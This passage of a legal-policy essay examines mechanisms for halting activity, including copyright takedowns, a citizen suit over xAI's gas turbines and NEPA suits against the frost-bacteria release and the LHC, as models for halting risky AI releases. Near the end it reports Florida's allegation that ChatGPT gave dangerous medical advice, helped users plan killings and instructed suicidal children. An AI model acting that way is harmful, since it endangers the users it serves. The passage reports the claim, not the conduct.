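In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled on how carefully a sender must consider fair use before issuing a copyright takedown notice. Channel 781, a volunteer news outlet in the city of Waltham, had posted clips of government meetings filmed by the local public-access station. In September 2023 the station sent notices about fifteen clips, and YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The employee who chose the clips had read an email about fair use and watched a short YouTube video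 on the subject. The judge thought the employee's analysis may have been deficient but dismissed the claim, because the employee had considered fair use and sincerely believed his conclusion. It made no difference whether the station had also wanted to silence criticism of local officials.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represents the channel, plans to appeal. It argues that the ruling reduces the duty to consider fair use to little more than a formality. The law professor Eric Goldman sees the case as an example of the "inevitable futility" of most such claims in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*. Even if the channel had won, the ruling would have come too late for the election.

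### The few who have paid

Diebold, which made electronic voting machines, was the first company a court held liable under section 512(f). After someone leaked internal emails that revealed flaws in the machines, Diebold sent internet providers dozens of letters demanding the emails' removal. According to Stanford CIS (2004), a law-school centre that helped bring the case, Swarthmore College made two students take the emails down. Another company indicated that it might cut off Online Policy Group, a small nonprofit provider, because a site the group hosted linked to the emails.

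The students and the group sued. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), the judge found that no reasonable copyright holder could have believed that certain parts of the archive were protected by copyright, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Diebold then agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees, according to EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*.

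That reasoning would be less useful today. Later in 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled in another case that only the sender's actual belief matters, the test it applied in Lenz. Diebold might have lost under that test too, since it had never sued anyone for infringement and the judge also found signs that it had used copyright to suppress embarrassing material.

People who win under section 512(f) have often faced an opponent who never came to court, according to Goldman's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*. In one such case, a court awarded $12,000 in damages and $34,000 in legal fees (Goldman, 2025, *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?*). TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports a much larger sum, but the YouTuber in that 2024 case had admitted fault and did not contest the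 claim over his notices.

Suppose an online shop gains $500 each time it gets a rival's listing removed for two weeks. A bill of $46,000, the total in the first of those cases, would deter the shop only if it expected to pay that much for more than about one notice in 90. If it expects to pay for one in 1,000, each notice brings in $500 at an average cost of $46. The awards would be large enough to deter abuse if senders were more likely to have to pay them.

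Section 512(f) can also leave victims with fewer options than they would have without it. State law often lets a business sue someone who wrongfully interferes with its sales, but many federal courts have held that section 512(f) replaces such claims. In September 2026 an Oregon judge allowed a section 512(f) claim over notices that had led Etsy and Shopify to remove artwork and suspend online stores, but dismissed the state-law claim over the same notices. Lawmakers writing a compensation rule for AI halts would need to say whether developers could still bring ordinary claims, or a weak rule might replace stronger claims.

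### How many notices are wrong

Notices pass privately between companies, so nobody has a complete count of wrongful takedowns. The most detailed evidence is more than ten years old. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took a random sample from 108 million removal requests made over six months in 2013, nearly all to Google's search engine, and checked it by hand with a team of law students.

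About 4% of requests targeted material that did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests in the full set had the wrong target. Nearly 30% of requests were questionable, including the mismatches. About 15% may not have identified the work or the alleged copy clearly enough, and about 7% raised a question of fair use.

A critic on a University of Akron blog objected that a sample of only 1,826 requests, covering one search engine, could not support proposals to reform the whole system. The 30% figure also needs careful reading, because a request that describes a film badly may still point to a pirated copy of it. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites. Google helped fund the study but had no say in its methods or results.

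Software apparently produced all the requests in that sample. In a second sample, from Google's image search, most senders were individuals and small businesses, and 70% of the requests raised serious questions about their validity. When a halt is free, one determined person can make most of the requests. One woman sent 53% of the requests in this sample, and all of hers were probably invalid.

The two samples contained no sign of a counter-notice, a procedure Senator John Ashcroft had added to the bill at the last minute to protect users. Some of the targets were no doubt pirates with no defence, but Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* explains why innocent people might also keep quiet. A counter-notice invites the sender to sue, possibly in an unfriendly court, and exposes the user to a section 512(f) claim.

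Competitors have exploited the takedown system. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* describes two men who sent false notices against 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to rival T-shirt shops. They used invented names, impersonated celebrities such as Elon Musk, and allegedly advertised the method in a YouTube video. Google sued in 2023 and won by default in 2024, when a judge barred the men from sending more false notices.

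Google did not ask for money, and the men, who probably live in Vietnam, never answered the lawsuit. A larger penalty would have made little difference because an American court could not easily reach them. Google might have stopped them sooner by verifying their identities before acting on their notices, or by requiring a deposit.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

Congress used a faster version of this procedure in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate pictures and videos published without the consent of the person shown. That person, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request that briefly states a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to publication. The platform must remove the material within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing these duties in May 2026. The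 FTC (2026) applies them to AI-generated images as well as real ones, and warns of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

*The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a platform that removes an image in good faith is immune from liability under the act even if the image was lawful. It quotes critics who object that the person who posted the image has no way to challenge the removal. The act has no counter-notice process and, unlike section 512(f) of copyright law, does not make people who knowingly file false reports liable for damages.

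Suppose a platform thinks a report has only a 2% chance of being valid. Ignoring it could lead to an average penalty of about $1,060, while removing the image carries almost no legal risk, so the platform will remove nearly everything people report.

Quick removal without an appeal is easier to defend for intimate images than for copyright. People can copy an intimate image within hours, and the harm to the person shown may never end, whereas taking a lawful picture offline usually does little harm. This justifies removing the image quickly, but it does not explain the lack of an appeal. The poster could have a hearing while the image stayed down, without further harm to the person shown.

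### Free halts and AI releases

A similar law for AI could apply to the sites that host models. Suppose a site would be liable for a dangerous model unless it withheld the model within 48 hours of a complaint. A site with thousands of models earns little from any one of them, so it would withhold almost any model that drew a complaint. The university laboratory could stop Friday's release without paying anything if it complained before the first downloads. Anyone with a grudge could do the same, and so could a rival with far more to gain than a T-shirt seller.

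A large developer would fight much harder than Lenz did. Her video earned no money, and without free lawyers she would have had little reason to sue. A developer losing millions of dollars would answer the complaint immediately and could afford years of litigation, so the lack of counter-notices in the 2013 samples is a poor guide to how it would behave. A student who publishes a model for free is in much the same position as Lenz.

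Under the *Lenz* standard, though, even a rich developer would have to prove what the complainant really believed. It would also have to sit through the waiting period.

Urban and colleagues recommend requiring senders to swear that their claims are accurate, lowering the standard for damages, raising the penalties, and keeping a public archive of notices. These changes would be useful for AI halts. But Urban and colleagues would also abolish the ten-day wait before material goes back up. That would defeat the purpose of halting an irreversible release, because the developer could publish the weights as soon as it had sent a counter-notice.

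A short halt with a hearing within a week, as in the trade-secret statute, would work better for AI because the weights would stay unpublished until a judge had seen the evidence. Complainants should have to prove their identity and submit their test results at the start, and those who are grossly careless should be liable even if they sincerely believed their claim.

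## Citizen suits: the challenge to xAI's gas turbines

In a citizen suit, private people sue a violator to enforce a public law. Unlike a copyright complaint, which can take a video down before any judge sees it, a citizen suit stops nothing until a judge agrees. The NAACP, an American civil-rights organization, has brought one to shut down dozens of gas turbines that power a data centre for xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. The suit is about air pollution, and the NAACP could make the same claims if the turbines powered a steelworks. But xAI needs electricity to train and run its models, so losing the turbines could slow its work on AI.

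### How a citizen suit works

Congress added citizen suits to the Clean Air Act in 1970 because it expected regulators not to act on some violations. Private plaintiffs can sue a company that breaks an emission limit or builds a large source of pollution without the required permit. For most claims, they must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. If the government is already suing the company and pursuing the case diligently, citizens can join that suit but can't start a separate one.

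A plaintiff who wins collects no damages. The judge can order the company to comply and pay penalties, which go to the US Treasury. The judge can also make the company pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which lets nonprofit groups bring cases they could not otherwise afford. These rules remove most of the profit from suing, although a competitor could still gain from the halt.

The plaintiff also needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that people were injured when a reasonable fear of pollution kept them from using a river. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury could remedy that injury by deterring further violations.

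The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies on injuries of this kind. Two members live less than a mile from the turbines. One, a cancer survivor with a heart condition, worries about the air while she gardens, and the other now keeps his garage door shut. A nurse moved house to get away. The brief also uses the company's own modelling of a cleaner plant planned for the same site. As far as 20 kilometres away, even that plant's pollution would exceed a threshold that regulators use in permit reviews.

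### From Memphis to Southaven

The dispute began at xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP sent a notice of intent to sue over the turbines there in June 2025, and the county issued a permit for 15 of them the next month. The permit requires equipment of a type often designed to remove more than 90% of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. xAI had applied for the permit months before the notice, so the notice may have had little to do with the county's decision.

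That July an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, a mile from the company's second data centre. On July 25 xAI told the state regulator that it planned to install "temporary" turbines. The regulator replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. Construction had started by August 1.

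The number of turbines then grew faster than the lawsuit advanced. The June figure is from court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), and the others are from the NAACP's brief.

| Date | Legal step | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2025 | The regulator says xAI needs no permit | None |
| February 13, 2026 | The NAACP gives notice | 27 |
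| April 14, 2026 | The NAACP sues | 33 |
| June 15, 2026 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the suit | 57 |

The NAACP sued exactly 60 days after its notice. Its lawyers, from Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, claim that xAI and MZX built the plant without the construction permit that Mississippi requires for any new stationary source. They also claim that the plant is a "major" source, which needs a stricter permit and the best available pollution controls. The threshold for a major source is 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and the 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides.

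The NAACP ridicules the idea that the turbines are mobile. A typical one is almost 100 feet long, weighs more than 200,000 pounds and stands on a concrete pad, connected to gas and water lines. The NAACP also argues that the law contains no exemption for temporary plants. The state gave MZX a permit in March 2026, but for a different set of turbines with better controls.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and controls for them. The NAACP could meet the *Winter* standard more easily than the university laboratory in the Friday example could, because its members were already breathing the pollution.

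### The government takes xAI's side

Under the Clean Air Act, the government is meant to displace a citizen suit by prosecuting the polluter itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department instead asked to join the xAI case as a plaintiff and then have it permanently dismissed, without prosecuting anyone. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* describes the department's argument as novel. Under that argument, the executive branch could end a citizen suit whenever it thought the case conflicted with federal priorities, national security or the public interest.

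The EPA joined the request in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). In January the agency had confirmed that large gas turbines need permits, as the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) pointed out. In October xAI told an appeals court, in support of the government, that the American military was relying on Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict.

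The courts have so far sided with the NAACP. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that would give the government that power, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection.

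On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown held the turbines were not mobile sources. The state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but this did not bind the court. Brown also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits unconstitutionally hand the president's powers to private people, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

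The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not decide whether the company broke the law. In late November, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* still listed no decision on the injunction. The NAACP was apparently still waiting in early December 2026, seven months after it had asked for one.

Penalties alone might not make xAI stop. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so if the judge counted each of the two claims as one violation, xAI would owe up to about $249,000 a day. In the earlier illustration, leaving 100,000 rented chips idle wasted $4.8 million a day. A company in that position would keep the turbines running and pay the penalties, as under Rule 2, which explains why the NAACP also wants an injunction.

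### Who bears the loss if the injunction is wrong

The NAACP asked the judge to require no bond, or only a token one. Without a bond, xAI would bear the whole loss if it obeyed an injunction and then won at trial.

American judges have often accepted this in environmental cases. In *Friends of the Earth v. Brinegar* (1975), a dispute over the expansion of San Francisco's airport, the trial judge set a bond of $4.5 million. The Ninth Circuit cut it to $1,000 because the larger sum would have denied the group a meaningful appeal. In the Fifth Circuit, which includes Mississippi, a judge may choose to require no security.

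The plaintiffs care so much about the bond because few nonprofit groups could pay for one that covered an AI company's full loss, however strong their case. A three-month halt that idled 100,000 chips would waste about $430 million. Robertson quotes a 1974 bond company rate of about $20 a year for each $1,000 of cover. At that rate, a bond for the full loss would cost more than $8 million a year, and the bond company would probably want collateral too.

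Robertson defends small bonds mainly in constitutional suits against the government. If a judge wrongly delays a government policy, millions of taxpayers share the loss, whereas a few plaintiffs would have to pay for the bond themselves. The government may also save money while a policy is on hold. And when the government violates someone's rights, no later payment fully makes up for it.

President Trump took the opposite view in a March 2025 memorandum, issued when his administration faced more than a hundred lawsuits. He told government lawyers to ask for security under Rule 65(c) whenever plaintiffs sought a preliminary injunction against the government. He wanted to discourage weak suits and make the groups behind them, rather than taxpayers, pay for mistaken orders. Judges were unreceptive to such requests in several cases that year, and one set "a nominal bond of zero dollars" in a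 suit over diversity programmes.

The memorandum does not apply to a suit between the NAACP and a private company, but the argument for requiring real security is stronger in such a suit. xAI, unlike the government, cannot spread its loss across taxpayers, and Robertson accepts that bonds make considerable sense in commercial disputes, where a wrongful injunction can cause measurable financial harm. A plaintiff who risks nothing also has little reason to ask for a narrower injunction. In April, only 14 of the 33 turbines at Southaven had suitable controls for smog-forming pollution. If the NAACP had been required to pay for a wrongful halt, it might have asked the judge to stop only the other 19.

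In 2025, one judge excused plaintiffs from posting a bond because they would probably win. Robertson points out that this reasoning would abolish almost all bonds, since a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win to get an injunction at all.

Two intermediate rules look more promising. Robertson suggests that a bond of a few thousand dollars can deter frivolous requests without shutting out serious ones, and cites a mining case in which the judge set $5,000. Robertson also cites the law professor Rhonda Wasserman's proposal to ask plaintiffs too poor for a large bond to make a stronger case for the injunction instead. That would suit the NAACP, whose claims depend mostly on whether the law required a permit. Neither rule compensates a company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars to a mistaken order. Only a public fund could do that without keeping the plaintiffs out of court.

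### How often plaintiffs abuse these suits

Most claims about abuse in the xAI case are advocacy. Earthjustice calls citizen suits a last resort for communities that regulators have failed, while the Justice Department treats this one as a threat to national security. The Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?* reports that the law professor Sarah Morath considers citizen suits effective, but this is her expert judgment rather than a measured result.

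Better data exist for a related kind of case, in which plaintiffs claim that a federal agency inadequately reviewed a project's environmental effects. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals in such cases from 2013 to 2022. The agencies won about 80% of them, and the appeals ended, on average, more than four years after the environmental review.

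Those figures suggest that many plaintiffs bring weak claims and that even an unsuccessful suit can create years of uncertainty. They do not show bad faith, because people can lose a case they sincerely believed in. They are also weak evidence about suits against polluters, where a missing permit or a company's own emissions data may prove most of the case. A long lawsuit does not necessarily stop the disputed activity, either. By December the xAI suit had lasted more than seven months, and the company had added turbines during that time.

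Settlements are harder to assess. Michael Greve, a critic of citizen suits, argued in 1990 that environmental groups had a financial reason to choose easy targets under the Clean Water Act, because companies often settled by paying legal fees and funding environmental projects instead of sending penalties to the Treasury. But a settlement can also be the quickest way to reduce pollution. To judge a settlement, a researcher would need to know how serious the violations were and whether the company then fixed them.

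### What a citizen suit for AI safety would need

The NAACP has to prove only that xAI built a large source of pollution without a permit, not that the turbines made anyone ill. The university laboratory would have no such rule to enforce unless lawmakers created one. They could ban the release of untested models, and such a ban would also protect careful outsiders under German law. A citizen could then sue over a missing test without proving that the model was dangerous.

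A judge can find facts of that kind. A turbine's size is in the manufacturer's specifications, and a developer's records could show how much computing power it had used for training and which tests it had run. Whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen is a much harder question, on which experts may disagree. But a dangerous model may satisfy a simpler rule. Likewise, the cleaner plant planned for Southaven would have a permit and still emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

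The timetable would have to be much shorter. A 60-day notice period would end long after Friday's release, and so would a seven-month wait for an injunction. Lawmakers could reduce the notice to a day and require a hearing within a week, as the trade-secret statute does.

Standing may be the hardest part. People living near the turbines can claim an injury that others don't share, but a pandemic could reach anyone, and federal courts usually turn away people whose complaint is the same as everybody else's. A widely shared injury can still be enough if it is concrete. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they were entitled to by statute. Congress could similarly give the public a right to see a model's safety tests, though someone whose only injury was missing information might win the test results but not a halt. State courts are another possibility,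 since federal standing rules do not bind them.

Congress could also offer a reward to people who sue. Under the False Claims Act, private people sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. They have standing even though the fraud did not injure them, because the government has in effect assigned them a share of its claim. But the act lets the government have their suits dismissed, a power the Justice Department has so far failed to get in Mississippi. The government would probably use that power to protect an AI developer the military relied on.

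## A gene release and a particle collider: suits to stop irreversible experiments

In May 1984, a federal judge stopped two scientists a week before they planned to put genetically engineered bacteria on a field in northern California. It would have been the first outdoor release of such organisms with US government approval. The plaintiffs, who included the activist Jeremy Rifkin and his Foundation on Economic Trends, argued that a legally required step had been skipped, as the NAACP had in Mississippi, so they did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous.

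### Three years' delay for a field of potatoes

Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some common bacteria produce a protein that helps ice form on leaves. The scientists had removed the gene for this protein and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones. In September 1982 they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at the university, to approve tests at six sites. An expert committee supported them by only 7 votes to 5, so the NIH director postponed a decision. After the scientists cut the plan to one site, the committee supported it by 19 votes to 0, and the director approved the test in June 1983.

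The missing step was a proper environmental study under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the statute at issue in *Winter*. In 1976, when NIH still banned outdoor releases, it had warned in its own study that escaped organisms might multiply and that ending an experiment would not stop their spread. But in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit found that the committee had dealt with this danger in a single sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The committee acknowledged that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away but said few would survive, and it did not consider what the survivors might do.

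The judges upheld the halt until NIH completed a proper assessment. They treated the missing assessment as an irreparable injury in itself, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that ecological damage was likely, though they probably would have to under *Winter*. But the judges lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving any other release, because NIH might still review each one adequately.

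NIH then did the assessment and found no likely impact. Lindow still chose to seek approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated the bacteria as a pesticide. The EPA approved the test, but in August 1986 a state judge halted it again, two days before it was due to start. Lindow planted his potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, on April 29, 1987, almost three years after the original date.

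Lindow and the university bore most of the loss. The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist* says the planting ended a five-year journey for him, though NIH's review took up part of that time. He also lost the chance to be first, because the company Advanced Genetic Sciences had sprayed similar bacteria on 2,400 strawberry plants in Brentwood, California, five days earlier. The spraying took less than 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*.

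The financial loss was probably modest, because a university field test brings in no revenue. When the state judge ordered the second halt, neither the university nor California's agriculture department could name any harm that a delay would cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Delays Test of Altered Bacteria by UC*. An AI developer facing a halt would name several.

The delay produced better answers. In November 1985 the EPA (1985) approved the company's strawberry test after finding that the altered bacteria would have no competitive advantage outside the plot, that very few would drift away, and that they did not cause plant disease. The NIH committee had skipped these questions. The EPA also required a 15-metre strip of bare soil around the plants and planned to take samples for a year or more. The lawsuit was only partly responsible for the improvement, since the EPA was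 applying its own pesticide law and a congressional report had criticized NIH's reviews before the judge stopped the test.

Rifkin's foundation also challenged the company's permit. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the judge held in March 1986 that the permit complied with the pesticide law. The test was still delayed by more than a year, partly through the company's own fault. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) mentions corporate missteps and a $13,000 EPA fine.

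The day before the Brentwood spraying, another state judge refused to stop it, finding "no credible evidence" that it could cause harm, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. Vandals who opposed the tests uprooted most of the strawberry plants before the spraying and later about half of Lindow's potatoes.

### A collider beyond the court's reach

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii, without a lawyer, to stop the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that it might destroy the Earth. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. CERN, a European intergovernmental organization, built it to study the basic laws of physics. Sancho and Wagner feared that a collision might produce a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, a "strangelet" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself,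 or a magnetic monopole, a particle that might set off a runaway reaction. The US government replied with a CERN safety report that found no basis for concern.

The plaintiffs used the same statute as Rifkin, arguing that American agencies should have studied the danger before helping to fund the collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. NEPA applies only to "major Federal actions", and the United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the construction cost, and attended CERN's council as a non-voting observer. Judge Helen Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

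Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The Ninth Circuit's short ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing. Even if it had, Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, and an order against the American government would not have affected the collider because the government did not control it.

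Opponents did no better in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty made CERN immune, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. An electrical fault during testing in 2008 damaged the machine and delayed the first collisions by more than a year, longer than any of the suits did.

### When every expert has a stake

No court had to weigh the danger, so the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) tried to work out in *The Black Hole Case* how a judge could have done it. He thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, but he believed that judges had the power to do so. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars supporting a mountainside. A landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train,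 but the judges refused to gamble with human life "at whatever odds".

Johnson argues that a judge could not settle the collider case by multiplying the probability of disaster by the harm it would cause. If the loss of humanity is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion risk outweighs any benefit, and only a risk of exactly zero can be ignored. In the main safety paper, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found "no risk of any significance", which could mean a tiny risk or none.

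Finite numbers are not much better. Judge Posner, who wrote the injunction formula, had analysed an older collider on Long Island, assuming a one-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world during its ten-year life. He put the present value of its scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, its running and construction costs at $1.7 billion and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion. Johnson then changed two of the guesses. In billions of dollars:

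Posner: 2.1 − 1.7 − (500,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = −0.1

Johnson: 3.0 − 1.7 − (180,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = +1.1

Posner meant his figures to favour the collider, so his negative result is stronger evidence against it than Johnson acknowledges. But a judge can make little use of a result that changes from a loss to a large gain when someone adjusts two guesses.

Judges usually turn to experts, but Johnson observes that the experts in this case feared either for their livelihoods or for their lives. The usual criteria for judging scientific evidence do not solve this problem. One is whether the theory can be tested, but the plaintiffs wanted to prevent that test. Another is whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but that community had spent decades planning the collider.

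Johnson would therefore have the judge examine how the scientists reached their conclusion, which a non-physicist can do with documents and witnesses. He suggests four sources of error.

| What may have gone wrong | Johnson's evidence |
|---|---|
| The theory is unreliable | In 1999 physicists said foreseeable colliders could not make black holes. By 2001 new theories suggested the new one could. CERN then relied on the black holes evaporating, but dropped that argument after a leading theorist questioned it. |
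| The work contains mistakes | Four physicists who reviewed the Long Island collider said a risk below 1 in 5,000 left a comfortable margin. They revised the paper after a colleague criticized it. |
| The group discourages doubt | CERN's John Ellis called critics "nuts", and a physicist who spoke out could expect to lose standing. |
| The reviewers are biased | Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black-hole safety had ties to CERN. |

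The possibility of mistakes can matter more than the risk that the scientists calculate. Johnson borrows a formula from Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford:

Chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

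The one-in-10,000 figure is the weak point, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A judge who picked one in a billion instead would reach the same answer as the scientists. Johnson's tests also count against almost any new field, where the theory is recent, the mathematics is hard and nearly everyone qualified works on the subject. The tests give a judge good reason to distrust a confident assurance, but little evidence of how dangerous the experiment is.

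They are more useful for deciding whether to order an independent review. Johnson cites the physicist Francesco Calogero, who proposed that one team assess an experiment objectively while another tries to prove it dangerous. A judge could briefly halt an AI release for such a review if the developer's own staff had done all the safety tests. The judge should also check the halting party for bias. A rival company has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a university laboratory may want attention or funding.

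### Why a justified halt usually looks like a mistake

Suppose a judge had halted the collider for a year because of a one-in-a-million danger, on condition that the plaintiffs pay if the halt proved wrongful. Independent physicists then find no problem, and the collider runs safely. If "wrongful" means that the danger turned out not to be real, the plaintiffs would almost certainly have to pay CERN for the idle year, even if the precaution had been well worth its cost. This rule would be like calling fire insurance a mistake because the house never burned down.

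If the judge refuses the halt and the disaster happens, the plaintiffs are right but collect nothing. Johnson jokes that the only problem with suing CERN for damages after the end of the world would be practical. Compensation based on outcomes would therefore make the plaintiffs pay for nearly every false alarm, while CERN would never pay for the disaster they feared.

A safe start doesn't prove the critics wrong either, though Ellis told colleagues that the best answer to them was to get the collider working. In some of the disaster scenarios, a black hole would sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time before it grew dangerous. Similarly, a published AI model that does no harm in its first year might help someone make a pathogen in its second, so a court would have to choose a date on which to declare the halt wrongful. If a judge halts an experiment permanently, nobody can find out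 whether the critics were right.

The bacteria case suggests a solution. The field tests apparently did no harm, so judging by the outcome, the 19 experts were right and the halt was unnecessary. But the university had no right to proceed in May 1984, because NIH had not done the study the law required. Under a rule like Germany's, which asks whether a halt was unjustified from the outset, the plaintiffs would have owed the university nothing. They might have owed something for the broader order that the appeal judges lifted, but only to a scientist with another release ready. NIH had approved just two others, and both had already failed for practical reasons.

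### Alarming theories and procedural duties

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result in the bacteria case but worried about its consequences. NIH had announced the experiment and invited comments, and Rifkin's foundation had said nothing until it sued. MacKinnon thought NIH would probably have answered an earlier objection without a lawsuit. He believed delaying tactics had held up the Alaska pipeline and nuclear power, and he warned that it would be a national catastrophe if they crippled genetic engineering. Johnson similarly fears that judges who halt whatever they can't understand would become "marionettes" for frivolous objectors.

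An alarming theory is not enough to win a suit based on a procedural duty. In 1985 the judges only had to read NIH's file to see that the agency had not answered an obvious question. Once the EPA had answered that question for the strawberry test, the foundation lost. Sancho and Wagner lost because no American agency had a duty to study the collider. None of these decisions required a judge to settle a dispute about biology or physics.

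But this filter does not depend on how dangerous the activity is. The collider suit would have failed even if the black-hole theory had been correct, because the outcome depended on who had paid for the machine and who controlled it. Johnson thinks the plaintiffs could have sued CERN itself in Illinois, where a laboratory was due to process some of the collider's data, and asked a judge to halt the experiment as unreasonably dangerous even if it broke no safety law. Such orders are rare, and the judge would have had to assess the danger. NEPA, by contrast, requires an agency only to consider a danger, not to prevent it, so a successful suit would have paused the project only until officials had written a report.

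A determined opponent can also keep finding unanswered questions. An AI law could limit this by requiring developers to address only the dangers that they or a regulator had already identified, as NIH identified the spread of bacteria in 1976. If a developer's own safety policy listed help with pathogens as a serious risk, the laboratory could ask a judge to check whether the developer had tested for it before Friday. The law could also require outsiders who had fair notice of a release to raise their objections before going to court, which would meet MacKinnon's complaint. The halt would end when the developer completed the missing assessment, unless the results gave a reason to extend it.

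## Lawsuits to halt AI developers: Florida v. OpenAI and private claims

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. He relied mainly on Florida's consumer-protection law. Unlike the opponents of the frost bacteria, who had won by pointing to a study that a federal agency had skipped, he had no such omission to cite. Three private plaintiffs had already tried to halt parts of AI developers' work. A German consumer group sued Meta, music publishers sued Anthropic, and a stalking victim sued OpenAI.

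### How a consumer lawsuit became a request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. According to the privacy group EPIC (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some of them plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The complaint (Florida Attorney General, 2026) makes ten claims. Four fall under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and permanent orders against various practices, but it did not specifically ask the court to halt the development of new models.

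OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because one claim relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida asked on July 10 for the case to return to state court. The federal court agreed by early September, ruling that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that merely rested on a breach of federal law, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The two sides had spent at least two months arguing over which court should hear the case, a delay that matters little to a plaintiff seeking damages but would be far too long for one trying to stop a release due within days.

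On September 28 Uthmeier filed a motion in the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his requests, and the table compares them with the June complaint.

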